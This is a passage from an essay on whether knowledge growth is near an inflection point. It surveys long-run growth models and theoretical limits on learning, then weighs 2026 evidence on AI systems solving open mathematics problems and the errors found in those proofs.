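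The original milestone forecast has done better, at least in Modis's judgement. *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2020) points out that an exponential trend would have produced new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he saw none. The logistic trend put the next one around 2033, and he suggested it could be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. Unlike most evidence in this debate, these dates come from a trend published in advance. His finding counts against continued exponential growth, and even more against Korotayev's formula if taken literally. But Modis decided for himself what qualified as a milestone, and he had an interest in defending his forecast.

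*The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) uses a different list of 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire to AI, which Modis dates to 2023. That is ten years before the cluster he had expected and only five years after the last of the exponential dates. Because the lists differ, AI's early arrival doesn't clearly refute his earlier forecast. It does show how much a forecast about milestones can depend on which ones are chosen, even when the same person chooses them.

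The 2026 article also gives a theoretical reason to expect a decline. When someone pours cream into coffee, the cup is simple to describe at first, with white on top of black, and at the end, when everything is an even brown. It is most complex in between, when the two swirl together. Modis suggests that human society may be near this middle stage, though he admits that the mathematical relationship he uses does not always hold. Another weakness is that society, unlike the coffee, keeps receiving energy from outside and can use it to go on building new structures.

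To measure complexity, Modis assumes that all his milestones are equally important and that a milestone's importance equals the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. The complexity added is then 1 divided by that time in years, the quantity Korotayev calls the rate. For example, Modis dates the internet to 1995, 28 years before AI, so it scores 1/28, or 0.036. He fits a bell-shaped curve, the slope of a logistic, to the first 13 scores. AI has no score yet, because nobody knows when the next milestone will come.

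The curve's three constants are its steepness (α = 0.8119), the ceiling of the underlying logistic (M = 0.1849), and the position of the peak (x₀ = 13.71). The curve gives the first milestone a score of 0.000005, reasonably close to the 0.0000025 that follows from his dates. The score at the peak is M × α/4, or about 0.0375.

The curve peaks just before AI, which is milestone 14. AI's predicted score is 0.037, the highest of any milestone. The next milestone would follow 27 years later, in 2050, and the one after that around 2085. Because the curve is symmetrical, the gaps would eventually stretch to hundreds of thousands of years again.

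This fit supports the midpoint reading more directly than any of the others, but it is fragile. None of the 13 scores is lower than the one before, so the data contain no decline. The position of the peak depends on how the last few scores level off, and these come from gaps of 46, 46 and 28 years. If Modis had dated AI to 2012, when AlexNet won the image-recognition contest, the last gap would be 17 years and the internet's score would rise from 0.036 to 0.059, far above the top of his curve. The horizontal axis also counts milestones instead of years, so the 400,000 years between the first two count as a single step.

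Modis finds some support in population growth. On his logistic fit, the yearly increase in population peaked in 1997, and the complexity curve follows 23 to 25 years later, about the time a newborn takes to become a productive adult. He doesn't claim this proves a causal link. If there is one, fewer births should eventually mean fewer inventions, but only while people do most of the inventing.

### Growth modes and world output

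Economic output avoids some of the problems with milestones, because it adds up everything people produce instead of a few famous events. Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) models two million years of estimated world output as a series of growth modes, which are long periods of roughly constant doubling time.

| Growth mode | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years |
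| Farming | 909 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years |

The figure for industry implies growth of almost 12% a year. The world economy has never grown that fast, but on this fit the industrial economy is still accelerating toward that rate. In later work Hanson uses a doubling time of about 15 years, which is closer to what economists have measured.

In the table, growth was about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. Hanson concluded that this weakly suggests a new mode within the next century, with a doubling time measured in days. That would be an enormous upturn, but the third of its kind, so his model supports the upturn reading and counts against uniqueness. The evidence is weak because the pattern consists of only two switches. The model also assumes steady growth within each mode, whereas Yakovenko finds that population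 growth was already speeding up between 3000 BCE and 1700, before industry.

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) treats the acceleration as a continuous process instead of a series of switches. In his model, the growth rate of world output tends to rise with the size of the economy, but random shocks push it up or down. The model therefore produces a range of possible futures, and in the median one, output becomes infinite in 2047. Roodman takes this as a sign that the long-run pattern is unstable, and doesn't expect infinite output. When he adds exhaustible natural resources to the model, the economy can also collapse.

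Roodman's model therefore supports the upturn reading only if the old acceleration resumes. Earlier fits to world output are a reason for caution. Rein Taagepera in 1976, and Korotayev with colleagues thirty years later, fitted curves that reached infinity in 2005. According to Korotayev, output and population had both already begun to depart from their curves around 1973. Each decade of ordinary growth pushes the fitted date of infinity later, which probably explains part of the gap between 2005 and Roodman's 2047.

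Growth could accelerate again if something restored the feedback loop between population and new ideas, which broke when birth rates fell. AI systems that do research might restore it, because building more of them doesn't depend on how many children people want. But formulas fitted to past growth can't show whether this will happen, because the loop has never run on machines.

The output figures also depend heavily on the population figures. Hardly anyone recorded economic output before about 1800, so economists usually estimate it by multiplying population by an assumed income per person close to subsistence. For nearly all of the two million years, the output curve is the population curve in different units, so the two count as one piece of evidence for acceleration.

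## Whether there is a limit to what can be learned

Premise 4 is that there is a limit to what can be learned. Modis assumes such a limit when fitting logistic curves, but fitting a curve to past growth cannot show that one exists. Evidence for a limit has to come from physics and theories of learning, and it also depends on which truths we decide are worth counting.

### The logistic model of knowledge

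Sandberg expresses the premise by applying the logistic equation to knowledge:

X′ = r(K − X)X

Here X is knowledge, X′ is its growth per year, K is the knowledge ceiling and r is a constant. Growth increases with X because earlier discoveries help people make new ones. It also increases with K − X, the amount still undiscovered, because discoveries get harder to make as fewer remain. Sandberg includes a ceiling because, he suggests, the universe may have finite complexity and so contain only a finite number of useful facts about nature.

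As on any logistic curve, growth is fastest at half the ceiling, which here means when people know half of what is learnable.

The early growth rate, g = rK, also determines how long it takes people to go from knowing 10% of what can be learned to knowing 90%. In this model the ratio of known to unknown, X/(K − X), grows exponentially at rate g throughout. The ratio has to rise 81-fold, from 1/9 to 9, which takes ln(81)/g, or about 4.39/g, years.

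| Early growth rate | From 10% to 90% | From 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 220 years | 460 years |
| 4% a year | 110 years | 230 years |
| 20% a year | 22 years | 46 years |
| 100% a year | 4.4 years | 9.2 years |

(Growth compounds continuously here, so 100% a year means doubling about every eight months.)

Nobody has measured K or X. Even with an agreed unit of knowledge, early data would not reveal the ceiling, K, because early growth depends almost entirely on the product of K and r. Doubling K and halving r would leave early growth nearly unchanged.

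This ignorance affects the date of the midpoint much less than its height. If people know a millionth of what is learnable and g is 4%, the midpoint is about 345 years away. If they know only a trillionth, it is about 690 years away. A millionfold error about the ceiling moves the date by about three and a half centuries, a very short time in the history of life. So if the model is right and growth doesn't slow for other reasons, the midpoint is close on that scale for almost any plausible K. This supports the midpoint reading, but it assumes that K is finite.

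The halfway point is also specific to this equation. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* how to add a similar braking term to growth that starts faster than exponential. If the early growth is hyperbolic, with X′ proportional to X², the inflection point moves up to about 71% of the ceiling. On the Gompertz curve, another common S-shaped curve, it comes at about 37%. Any smooth curve that speeds up and then levels off at a ceiling must have an inflection point, but its position depends on more than the ceiling.

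### What logic and statistics rule out

There are at least four kinds of limits on learning: logical, statistical, evidential and physical. The first three put some truths out of reach, but infinitely many could remain, just as infinitely many whole numbers remain after you remove all the odd ones.

The best-known logical limit is the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a predictor existed, a programmer could use it to write a second program that takes the text of any program, checks whether that program would stop when given its own text, and does the opposite. When given its own text, this second program would stop if the predictor's output was "never stops" and run forever if the output was "stops". The predictor would be wrong either way, so it can't exist.

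The proof rules out a single method that works for every case, but it doesn't show that any particular case is unlearnable. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program could check 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop at the first exception. A universal halting test would settle the conjecture by determining whether this program ever stops. Without such a test, mathematicians need a proof specific to this problem, which they may still find.

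Statistical limits concern how much a learner can conclude from examples. In 1984 Leslie Valiant defined probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A learner sees some examples and chooses a rule. The task is learnable if a large enough sample makes it probable that the rule is approximately right, whatever source the examples come from. The user sets the required probability and accuracy in advance.

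Suppose a spam filter has to choose among N candidate rules, one of which is perfect. To have a chance of at least 1 − δ that its error rate is no more than ε, it needs at most

(ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε

examples. With a million rules, an error rate of 5% and a 1% risk of failure, that is 369 messages. With a trillion rules it is only 645, so a learner can search an enormous number of possibilities with modest data.

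The guarantee holds only if later messages come from the same source as the examples, so a filter trained on one company's mail may fail at another. The set of candidate rules must also be limited. If any list of messages could count as the definition of spam, the filter could learn nothing from the examples about messages it had not seen. Researchers measure the flexibility of a set of rules by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "everything between these two numbers is spam" can do this for two points but not for three, because no interval includes the outer two and leaves out the middle one. For yes-or-no questions, such as whether a message is spam, a task is PAC learnable exactly when the VC dimension is finite.

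Researchers hoped for a similar measure that would cover learning in general. Ben-David, Hrubeš, Moran and colleagues showed in *Learnability can be undecidable* (2019) that no such measure exists. In their example, a website owner wants to show the advertisement that interests the most visitors, but has only a sample of past visitors to go by. In the abstract version, visitors are points between 0 and 1, and each advertisement appeals to some finite set of points. The learner has to pick a finite set that will cover at least two-thirds of future visitors.

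They proved that the task is learnable only if two players can win a certain game. Alice gets a finite set of points and passes some of them, but not all, to Bob. Bob then has to name a finite set that includes everything Alice started with. If the points are whole numbers, Alice can send the largest one. Given 3, 8 and 20, she sends 20, and Bob names every whole number from 0 to 20. This strategy fails if the points can be any numbers between 0 and 1, because infinitely many of those numbers lie below any number Alice could send.

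Alice and Bob can win with a cleverer trick, and the task is learnable, if and only if finitely many sizes of infinity lie between the whole numbers and the points on a line. The standard axioms of mathematics, known as ZFC, don't settle whether the number is finite, so nobody can use them to prove or disprove that the task is learnable. In the University of Waterloo's *Measuring AI's ability to learn is difficult*, Ben-David said this surprised researchers, who had long believed that a precise description of a task was enough to determine whether a machine could learn it.

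The result has less bearing on real machines than its title suggests. Hart (2019), in *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis*, points out that the winning strategies are arbitrary functions that no recognisable algorithm could follow. He proves that no reasonably well-behaved (technically, Borel measurable) learner exists, so he considers the task impossible. He adds that the example doesn't need points on a continuous line. If visitors are coded as fractions instead, Alice and Bob can win, although he leaves open whether this gives a useful learner. Ben-David and colleagues themselves trace the problem to defining learnability by the existence of a learning function rather than an algorithm.

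The word "undecidable" also has two meanings. Taylor (2019), in *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms*, uses "independent" for statements that the axioms can't settle and keeps "undecidable" for Turing's sense, which covers questions that no program can answer in finite time. The 2019 result is about independence. Later work also found undecidability in Turing's sense. *From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability* (2021) needs only whole numbers and objects a computer can handle. *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners* (2022) constructs families of learning tasks for which no procedure can sort the learnable from the unlearnable, except in trivial cases where the answer is the same for every task.

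These later results matter more for the knowledge ceiling, K. An obvious way to estimate K would be to list every possible question and count those a learner could answer. If no general procedure can sort the answerable questions from the rest, this method cannot work, even with unlimited computing power. K could still be finite, and people could find upper limits on it by other means.

### Missing evidence and finite memory

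Sometimes a truth can't be learned because the necessary evidence isn't available, and chaos is one cause. Suppose that small errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely would then extend the forecast by only 20 days, because a thousandfold is about ten doublings. Another thousandfold improvement would add another 20 days. Forecasting the weather on a particular afternoon ten years from now would require more precise measurements than any instrument could make.

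Lost history also limits what can be learned. Most of Sappho's poetry has disappeared, and if no copy or quotation survives, no amount of intelligence can recover the words. But better tools can move this limit. Scrolls charred by the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 were unreadable for centuries, until computers began to detect ink in X-ray scans of them. Distance sets a limit that no instrument can overcome, because space is expanding and light that leaves a sufficiently remote galaxy today will never reach Earth.

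Ord writes that even an optimal reasoner would not be omniscient. It would still need experiments to gain knowledge, and it might be unable to predict chaotic systems or the behaviour of other agents. The world also keeps producing new facts, such as tomorrow's weather, so a limit that includes facts about events would keep rising.

Physics limits how much anyone can remember. According to the Bekenstein bound, a system with radius R and total energy E can store at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. Sandberg calculates that the limit for a mass of one kilogram and a size of one metre is about 10⁴³ bits. If all the world's computers together hold 10²⁴ bits, roughly a hundred zettabytes, that one object could in principle hold 10¹⁹ times as much. Sandberg therefore considers such limits very wide, and says that at most they rule out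 infinite storage.

Ruling out infinite storage is enough to make K finite, though. A memory of n bits has only 2ⁿ possible states, so if physics allows only memories up to some maximum size, the number of different statements that any learner could ever hold is finite. This applies even to mathematics, since a theorem too long to fit in any possible memory can't be learned.

But a ceiling of this kind does not support the midpoint reading. With n at 10⁴³, there are 2 to the power of 10⁴³ possible statements, and a memory of 10⁴³ bits could store only a vanishingly small share of them. If even a tiny fraction of those statements are true and count as separate pieces of knowledge, any learner would fill its memory and stop growing with almost all of K still unlearned, so it would never get near half of K.

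### The case for a ceiling that matters

A more useful ceiling would concern what people can do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "technological maturity" for a state in which a civilisation has nearly as much control over nature, and nearly as much productive capacity, as is physically feasible. He presents the underlying idea in *The Future of Humanity* (2009) as the Technological Completion Conjecture, which is that if scientific and technological development doesn't effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

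The order of research affects when each capability arrives, but on this view it doesn't affect which ones are eventually developed. If nobody funds a technology, general progress in instruments and understanding should eventually make it so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Bostrom says the conjecture could be false if some possible technology is too difficult to develop even with endless effort, or if people never get round to developing one that they could have.

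He also describes a way to learn part of the list in advance, Eric Drexler's "theoretical applied science", which uses simulation and established physical laws to study devices that nobody can build yet. In a few cases, physics also sets a known maximum for performance. A message from London to New York must take at least about 19 milliseconds, the time light takes to cover the distance. Light travels about a third slower in glass fibre, so a message through an ideal direct cable would take about one and a half times the minimum. Message speed therefore cannot make another jump like the one made by the first transatlantic telegraph cable, which was one of the largest in the history of technology.

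Examples like this show that single capabilities have ceilings, but not that the list of capabilities is finite or nearly complete. Someone could accept the conjecture that people will acquire every capability on the list and still believe that the list never ends. The forum essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* goes further and describes technological maturity as the inevitable flattening of exponential growth into an S-curve, but it presents this as a basic assumption of its model.

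Robin Hanson argues that progress will flatten out because people find the most useful designs early. He accepts that the number of possible designs is effectively infinite, but he expects the rate of finding worthwhile improvements to eventually become astronomically slow. He thinks improvements in art and entertainment will continue somewhat longer but face the same problem, because a virtual world could become more detailed without limit while a human-like mind gained less and less from the extra detail. He admits that someone could create beings who care enormously about designs that take billions of years to find, but he sees little reason to expect this.

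This seems right about the very distant future, since growth at anything like today's rate can't continue for even a million years. But it leaves the date of the slowdown almost completely open. Hanson calls the end of innovation "soon" only on a scale of billions of years or more. He also expects another period of much faster growth first, in the near future.

Some people think the slowdown has already begun. In Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?*, John Horgan, who wrote *The End of Science*, argues that pure science, the attempt to understand nature rather than control it, is running into limits. He cites the economist Benjamin Jones, who found that researchers need more training and specialisation to reach the frontier of their fields, that teams are growing, and that patents per researcher have declined.

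All of this would happen even if there were no limit to what can be learned. The more people already know, the longer each new generation must train to reach the frontier, however much remains to be discovered. Part of this burden may be specific to humans, since developers can copy a trained machine without training it again.

Crawford, in *It's far too early to call "peak ideas"*, replies that some areas of innovation may slow down but history gives reason to expect new ones. If he is right, a slowdown in one field is weak evidence about the total opportunities for innovation. Steam engines stopped improving long ago, but computers, which had not been invented when the gains from steam were greatest, opened a new field. Someone estimating the total opportunities in 1850 could not have included semiconductors.

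### The case for knowledge without end

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that there is no limit to what people can learn. He claims that anything the laws of nature don't forbid is achievable with the right knowledge, which is close to Bostrom's conjecture. But he thinks the work will never be finished, because every good explanation solves some problems and exposes new ones, leaving infinitely more to learn. The theory of evolution, for example, explained how species arise and raised the question of how heredity works.

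If what can be learned is infinite, there is no midpoint to reach, because no finite amount of knowledge can be half of it. Sandberg's equation would also stop working, because its growth rate, rK, would be infinite.

Deutsch's view is hard to test, since a thousand more years of discovery would be consistent with either an endless supply of things to learn or a very large finite one. His own subject, physics, also offers a plausible counterexample. Richard Feynman compared finding the fundamental laws of physics to discovering America, which people could do only once. If those laws are few and physicists eventually find them all, one important part of knowledge has a limit. Deutsch's argument would then have to rest on what those laws allow, such as chemistry, life and minds.

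The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argues that science is inexhaustible. He takes from Kant the principle that each answer raises new questions. This could continue even if the universe is finite. The rules of chess fit on a page, but people have been finding new questions to ask about the game for centuries. In Rescher's view, a few laws of nature could likewise produce phenomena without end.

Rescher expects progress to slow. Under the logarithmic rule named after him, if the first ten units of effort produce one first-rate finding, reaching a second takes a hundred units in total, and a third takes a thousand. New instruments keep getting more expensive because scientists have already done the experiments that cheaper ones allow.

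Combining this rule with AI gives a curve that neither reading describes well. Suppose machines increase research effort very steeply for a few decades, after which annual effort stays constant at a high level. Findings come faster and faster at first. Once effort levels off, years 10 to 100 produce about as many findings as years 100 to 1,000. Growth speeds up and then slows down, so the curve has an inflection point in the strict sense, but the number of findings has no upper limit. Premise 4 is therefore one possible cause of a slowdown but isn't necessary for a strict inflection point, since a steep rise in the effort needed for each finding can also slow growth.

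Inventions may also become more numerous because people can combine them. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* says that nobody can say much about the long-run course of innovation, because it consists of things not yet known, but makes an exception for models of combination. The economist Martin Weitzman developed such a model in the 1990s. A hundred inventions can form 4,950 pairs and two hundred can form 19,900, so doubling the stock roughly quadruples the possibilities. If even 1% of the pairs work and each becomes a new invention, there are soon more pairs than anyone can test. This assumes the useful share stays at 1%. Hanson would expect it to fall as the good combinations run out, and it could fall faster than the number of pairs grows.

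Mathematics is the strongest candidate for a subject with no end. There are infinitely many prime numbers, and each new one is a new truth. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that new truths aren't all repetitive. If a set of axioms is consistent, can be listed by a computer, and is rich enough for ordinary arithmetic, then some true statements about whole numbers can't be proved from it. Adding one of these statements as an axiom still leaves others unprovable. A learner with finite memory would therefore have to choose which truths to store, because it could neither hold them all nor derive them all from a short list of principles.

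### Truths and capabilities

Distinguishing truths from useful capabilities resolves much of the disagreement. The digits of π never end, and each new one that computers work out is a truth that nobody knew before. Computers have worked out hundreds of trillions of digits, but about 40 are enough to calculate the circumference of the visible universe to within the width of an atom, so new digits stopped being useful for measuring circles long ago.

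A capability also requires fewer facts than the number of truths it covers. A child who can add has, in effect, learned every sum that fits on the page without memorizing any. If each sum counts as a separate fact, the ceiling K is enormous and humans know only a tiny fraction of it. K is much smaller if the method counts once, and people may already know a considerable part of it. The present therefore falls at a very different place on the curve depending on how knowledge is counted.

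In this argument, learnable knowledge means everything that is true and usable, so whether it has a limit depends on what counts as usable. If a truth is usable only when it lets someone do something new or do something better, a limit is quite plausible, and Bostrom and Hanson offer reasons for one. If satisfying curiosity also counts as a use, the case for no limit, made by Deutsch, Rescher and the mathematicians, is stronger.

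The strict sense fits the claim about a turning point better, because a world in which nobody could do anything new would have reached one even if mathematicians were still proving theorems. It makes premise 4 more believable but supports a smaller conclusion, that technology would be complete although learning could continue.

Nobody can tell in advance which truths will be useful. In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy gave number theory as an example of mathematics without any military use, but since the 1970s it has been used to protect secret messages. An estimate of the capability ceiling made in 1940 would have left this out, and present estimates probably have similar gaps. Lists based on known physics are therefore a better guide to how much progress remains than to where the limit is.

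### Whether intelligence has an upper bound

Intelligence could stop growing even if knowledge didn't. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. He and a colleague had already turned this definition into a number between 0 and 1, an agent's expected performance averaged over all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. The highest-scoring agent, AIXI, considers every computable explanation of what it has observed and picks the action with the best expected result. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so real machines can only approach it.

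Tic-tac-toe has such a bound, because a player who never makes a mistake can't be beaten and a cleverer player could do no better. Chess also has an optimal strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end, but that search is probably far too large for any computer people could build. Chess players can therefore keep improving towards a limit they are unlikely to reach. The real world is much more complex than chess, and Hutter leaves open whether intelligence there has an upper limit in any sense that matters.

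Whether growth in intelligence looks like an explosion can also depend on the scale used to measure it. Hutter imagines a chess program whose intelligence, I, rises steadily from 0 to a maximum of 1. Rescaling it as 1/(1 − I) gives 10 at 0.9, 1,000 at 0.999 and infinity at 1. He finds the original scale more natural because a program at 0.999 is barely worse than a perfect one.

Sandberg's model of knowledge has the same weakness, because its inflection point depends on how we measure progress. If we use the ratio of known to unknown, the same discoveries on the same dates show exponential growth with no inflection point. Counting discoveries is the more natural choice for knowledge, but for a machine's reliability the ratio of successes to failures may be just as natural. Ord makes a related point about the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete at a stated success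 rate. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test but could still lack abilities that the test doesn't cover.

Where humans stand on the scale is unknown. Hutter sees no good argument that they are near the top, and thinks machines could plausibly achieve more goals in more environments. He doubts that humans are close to optimal but can't rule it out. If they are, even machines with enormous computing power would be only somewhat more intelligent than people, and not incomprehensible to them. He adds that tiny differences near the top could still decide who wins, as fractions of a second do in a race.

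Deutsch argues that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that any being could understand, given enough time and memory. On this view, machines could be faster and remember more, but they would have no deeper kind of understanding. Hutter's comparison with animals counts against this. He thinks that dogs are more intelligent than worms and humans more intelligent than dogs, and that speed alone explains neither gap. Deutsch could answer that universality is a threshold and that only humans have crossed it.

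A bound on intelligence would not end learning. AIXI is the best possible learner, but it begins without any observations and has to learn by acting and observing the results. Two perfect learners could know very different things because one had been running for longer or had better instruments. If machines reached the bound, their intelligence would stop growing, and any further growth in knowledge would depend on speed, memory and evidence.

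Machines may also level off far below any such bound. Ord lists several lower ceilings, set by silicon chips, by what neural networks can do with a given amount of computing, and by gaps in the training data, especially in skills that people seldom put into words. Each would produce the flattening that the midpoint reading predicts, but a new kind of chip or source of data could start growth again. Researchers could therefore infer little about K from a plateau in AI until they had ruled out these other causes.

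## How fast machines could learn what remains

Even if there is a limit to what can be learned, the present is near the midpoint only if most of the remaining learning happens soon. Premise 3 is that machines could do this. The evidence is easy to misread because something can be new to a machine even if people have known it for years.

A machine could catch up with what people know very quickly and still be slow to discover anything new. In October 2025, for example, an OpenAI manager announced that the language model GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems, questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had found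 published solutions that Bloom had missed. That was useful, but it added nothing to what humanity knew.

### Why machines can learn faster than people

A language model learns by predicting the next word or word fragment (a token) in a text. Training software compares each prediction with the real token and slightly adjusts the model's connections to make the right answer more likely. After trillions of predictions, the connections hold much of what helps with the task, including grammar, facts and ways of arguing. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens in 2024, which is about 11 trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 250,000 years to finish them.

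Machines get this advantage from the volume of text they train on, because they learn much less from each word than people do. A child becomes fluent after hearing perhaps a hundred million words. A machine that needs many examples may therefore learn a subject with little written material more slowly than a person would.

Developers can make exact copies of a trained model. Each new human researcher needs years of training, but the copies need no further training. Running a thousand copies takes a thousand times as much computing power as running one.

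Copies can also pool what they learn. During training, developers usually run copies of a model on many processors, each with different text. Each copy calculates how its text should change the model's connections, and the software averages these changes and applies the average to every copy. Two surgeons can't combine what they learned in a day this way, so they have to describe it to each other. In principle, developers could use the same method to combine the experience of copies working in different laboratories. At present, most models' connections stay fixed while in use, so copies share experience through written notes or in the next round of training.

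Qi suggests that researchers could also pool experience by publishing an AI agent alongside each paper. Readers could ask the agent why the team chose one approximation and rejected another. Agents from two projects could compare assumptions and look for a discovery that combines both results. This would reduce the effort of communicating, which limits the size of human collaborations.

Finally, many copies can work at the same time, on different problems or on the same one. If each attempt at a problem has a one-in-three chance of success and the attempts are independent, at least one of three succeeds 70% of the time, and at least one of ten succeeds 98% of the time. But attempts by copies of one model aren't independent, because the copies have the same gaps.

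### Catching up with what people know

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in early 2025. One requires translating an ancient inscription. The organisers kept only questions that the leading models of the time got wrong, which guaranteed low initial scores, and the first models they tested scored below 10%. In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5% without tools such as web search.

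Even a perfect score would show only that a machine had caught up with the specialists who wrote the questions. It might not even show that, because the research group FutureHouse found published evidence against about 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers.

Mathematics offers a stricter test of catching up, because software can verify every logical step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) translates theorems from 50 papers in a leading journal into Lean. By 2 October 2026, the best system had submitted accepted proofs of 40 of these statements. Mathematicians had already published proofs of the theorems, but published proofs usually leave out many steps that a human reader can fill in but Lean can't.

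The First Proof project tests AI systems on mathematics problems that its contributors had solved in their own research but never published, so no model could have read the answers. In the second round, four systems submitted solutions to ten problems, and expert referees gave a passing grade to at least one solution for seven of them. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, note that these problems may still be too easy to challenge current systems.

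### New mathematics on a fixed budget

Adamczewski, of the research organisation Epoch AI, and Bloom built a harder test from unsolved problems. They were responding to the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce successes but not failures, so nobody knows the success rate. Bloom chose 68 conjectures still open in August 2026, each important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

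Each model had to prove or disprove each of the 68 conjectures in Lean, with one attempt, a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. The models had no internet access but could search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

One of the two was about colouring the points of a network so that no two points joined by a line have the same colour. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a network could need infinitely many colours even if every finite piece of it was extremely close to needing only two. Astra showed that if the pieces are close enough to needing two, three colours are always enough for the whole network. This took 15 hours and cost $218.

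The researchers then gave Astra further attempts, often with more money, and its total rose to five. One of the new solutions disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1931. He considered sets of n whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, and asked how small the largest number could be. He conjectured that it could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that it can fall below any fixed fraction of 2ⁿ if n is large enough.

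These extra attempts also show how much running many copies helps. Astra solved two of the five problems every time it tried, one in two of four attempts, and the other two in only one of three attempts each. A single attempt at either of those last two would probably have failed. But Astra also made 172 attempts at 56 other problems without solving any. Repetition helps with problems just within a model's reach but may be useless for harder ones. At first inspection, the copies' six solutions to the colouring problem used three different arguments.

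At $300 an attempt and a 3% success rate, each solution costs about $10,000. Including all the extra attempts, the five solutions cost more than $220,000, or more than $44,000 each, partly because some of the money paid for solving the same problems again.

The scores may understate what the models can do in mathematics, because writing a proof in Lean is sometimes far more work than finding it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that an earlier OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem in 18 pages, while the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. The test also leaves out finding good questions, which Adamczewski and Bloom say is the harder part of much mathematical research.

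The 3% figure soon stopped being a good guide to what AI could achieve without a fixed budget. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* page (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in a single release by OpenAI.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all from an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of these problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. The company had posed about 4,000 problems, so it reported results on roughly 9% of them.

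The average result took as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If OpenAI did not count failed attempts, and those cost as much as successful ones, the real cost per result was about eleven times higher. That would still be cheap compared with paying a mathematician for the months or years such a problem can take.

One of the claims is a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. In *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026), a mathematician told The New York Times that a human who did this would get "an instant Fields Medal", the highest honour in mathematics.

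These results count as new knowledge only if they are correct. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026), citing OpenAI's own description of the release, reports that about 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) gives a lower count of 127 problems, or 34%. A company representative said that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

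OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error in one had invalidated the other two, which depended on it. The company also repaired 14 others. These figures are a poor guide to the final error rate, because nobody could have read all 722 technical papers by then.

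More careful checking has found many mistakes, but most have been repairable. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a checking tool called OSVerify found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, some of them on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions survived revision. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the October results to be right or fixable, but he thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones (Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026)).

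AI systems can't yet replace the experts in this work. The same notes describe GPT-6 Pro's draft proof of a 2022 conjecture. OSVerify found a major error, GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three further AI reviews found no errors. OSVerify then found another error, which invalidated the proof.

Lean proofs are much more reliable, but Lean only checks that a proof establishes the statement someone typed in, which may differ from the one in the paper. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) gives an example from OpenAI's release in which the Lean version omits the manuscript's requirement that an object be two-dimensional. Even careful people make such mistakes. Mathematicians formalised the 50 *Annals* statements and reviewed them by hand, but later AI checks found errors in 11. In the public library that supplied 50 of Epoch AI's 68 conjectures, contributors had corrected misstated problems 511 times by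 early October.

A result may still be true when its code does not match the written paper. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge then showed that OpenAI's Lean code did not correspond to the paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a different solution, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports.

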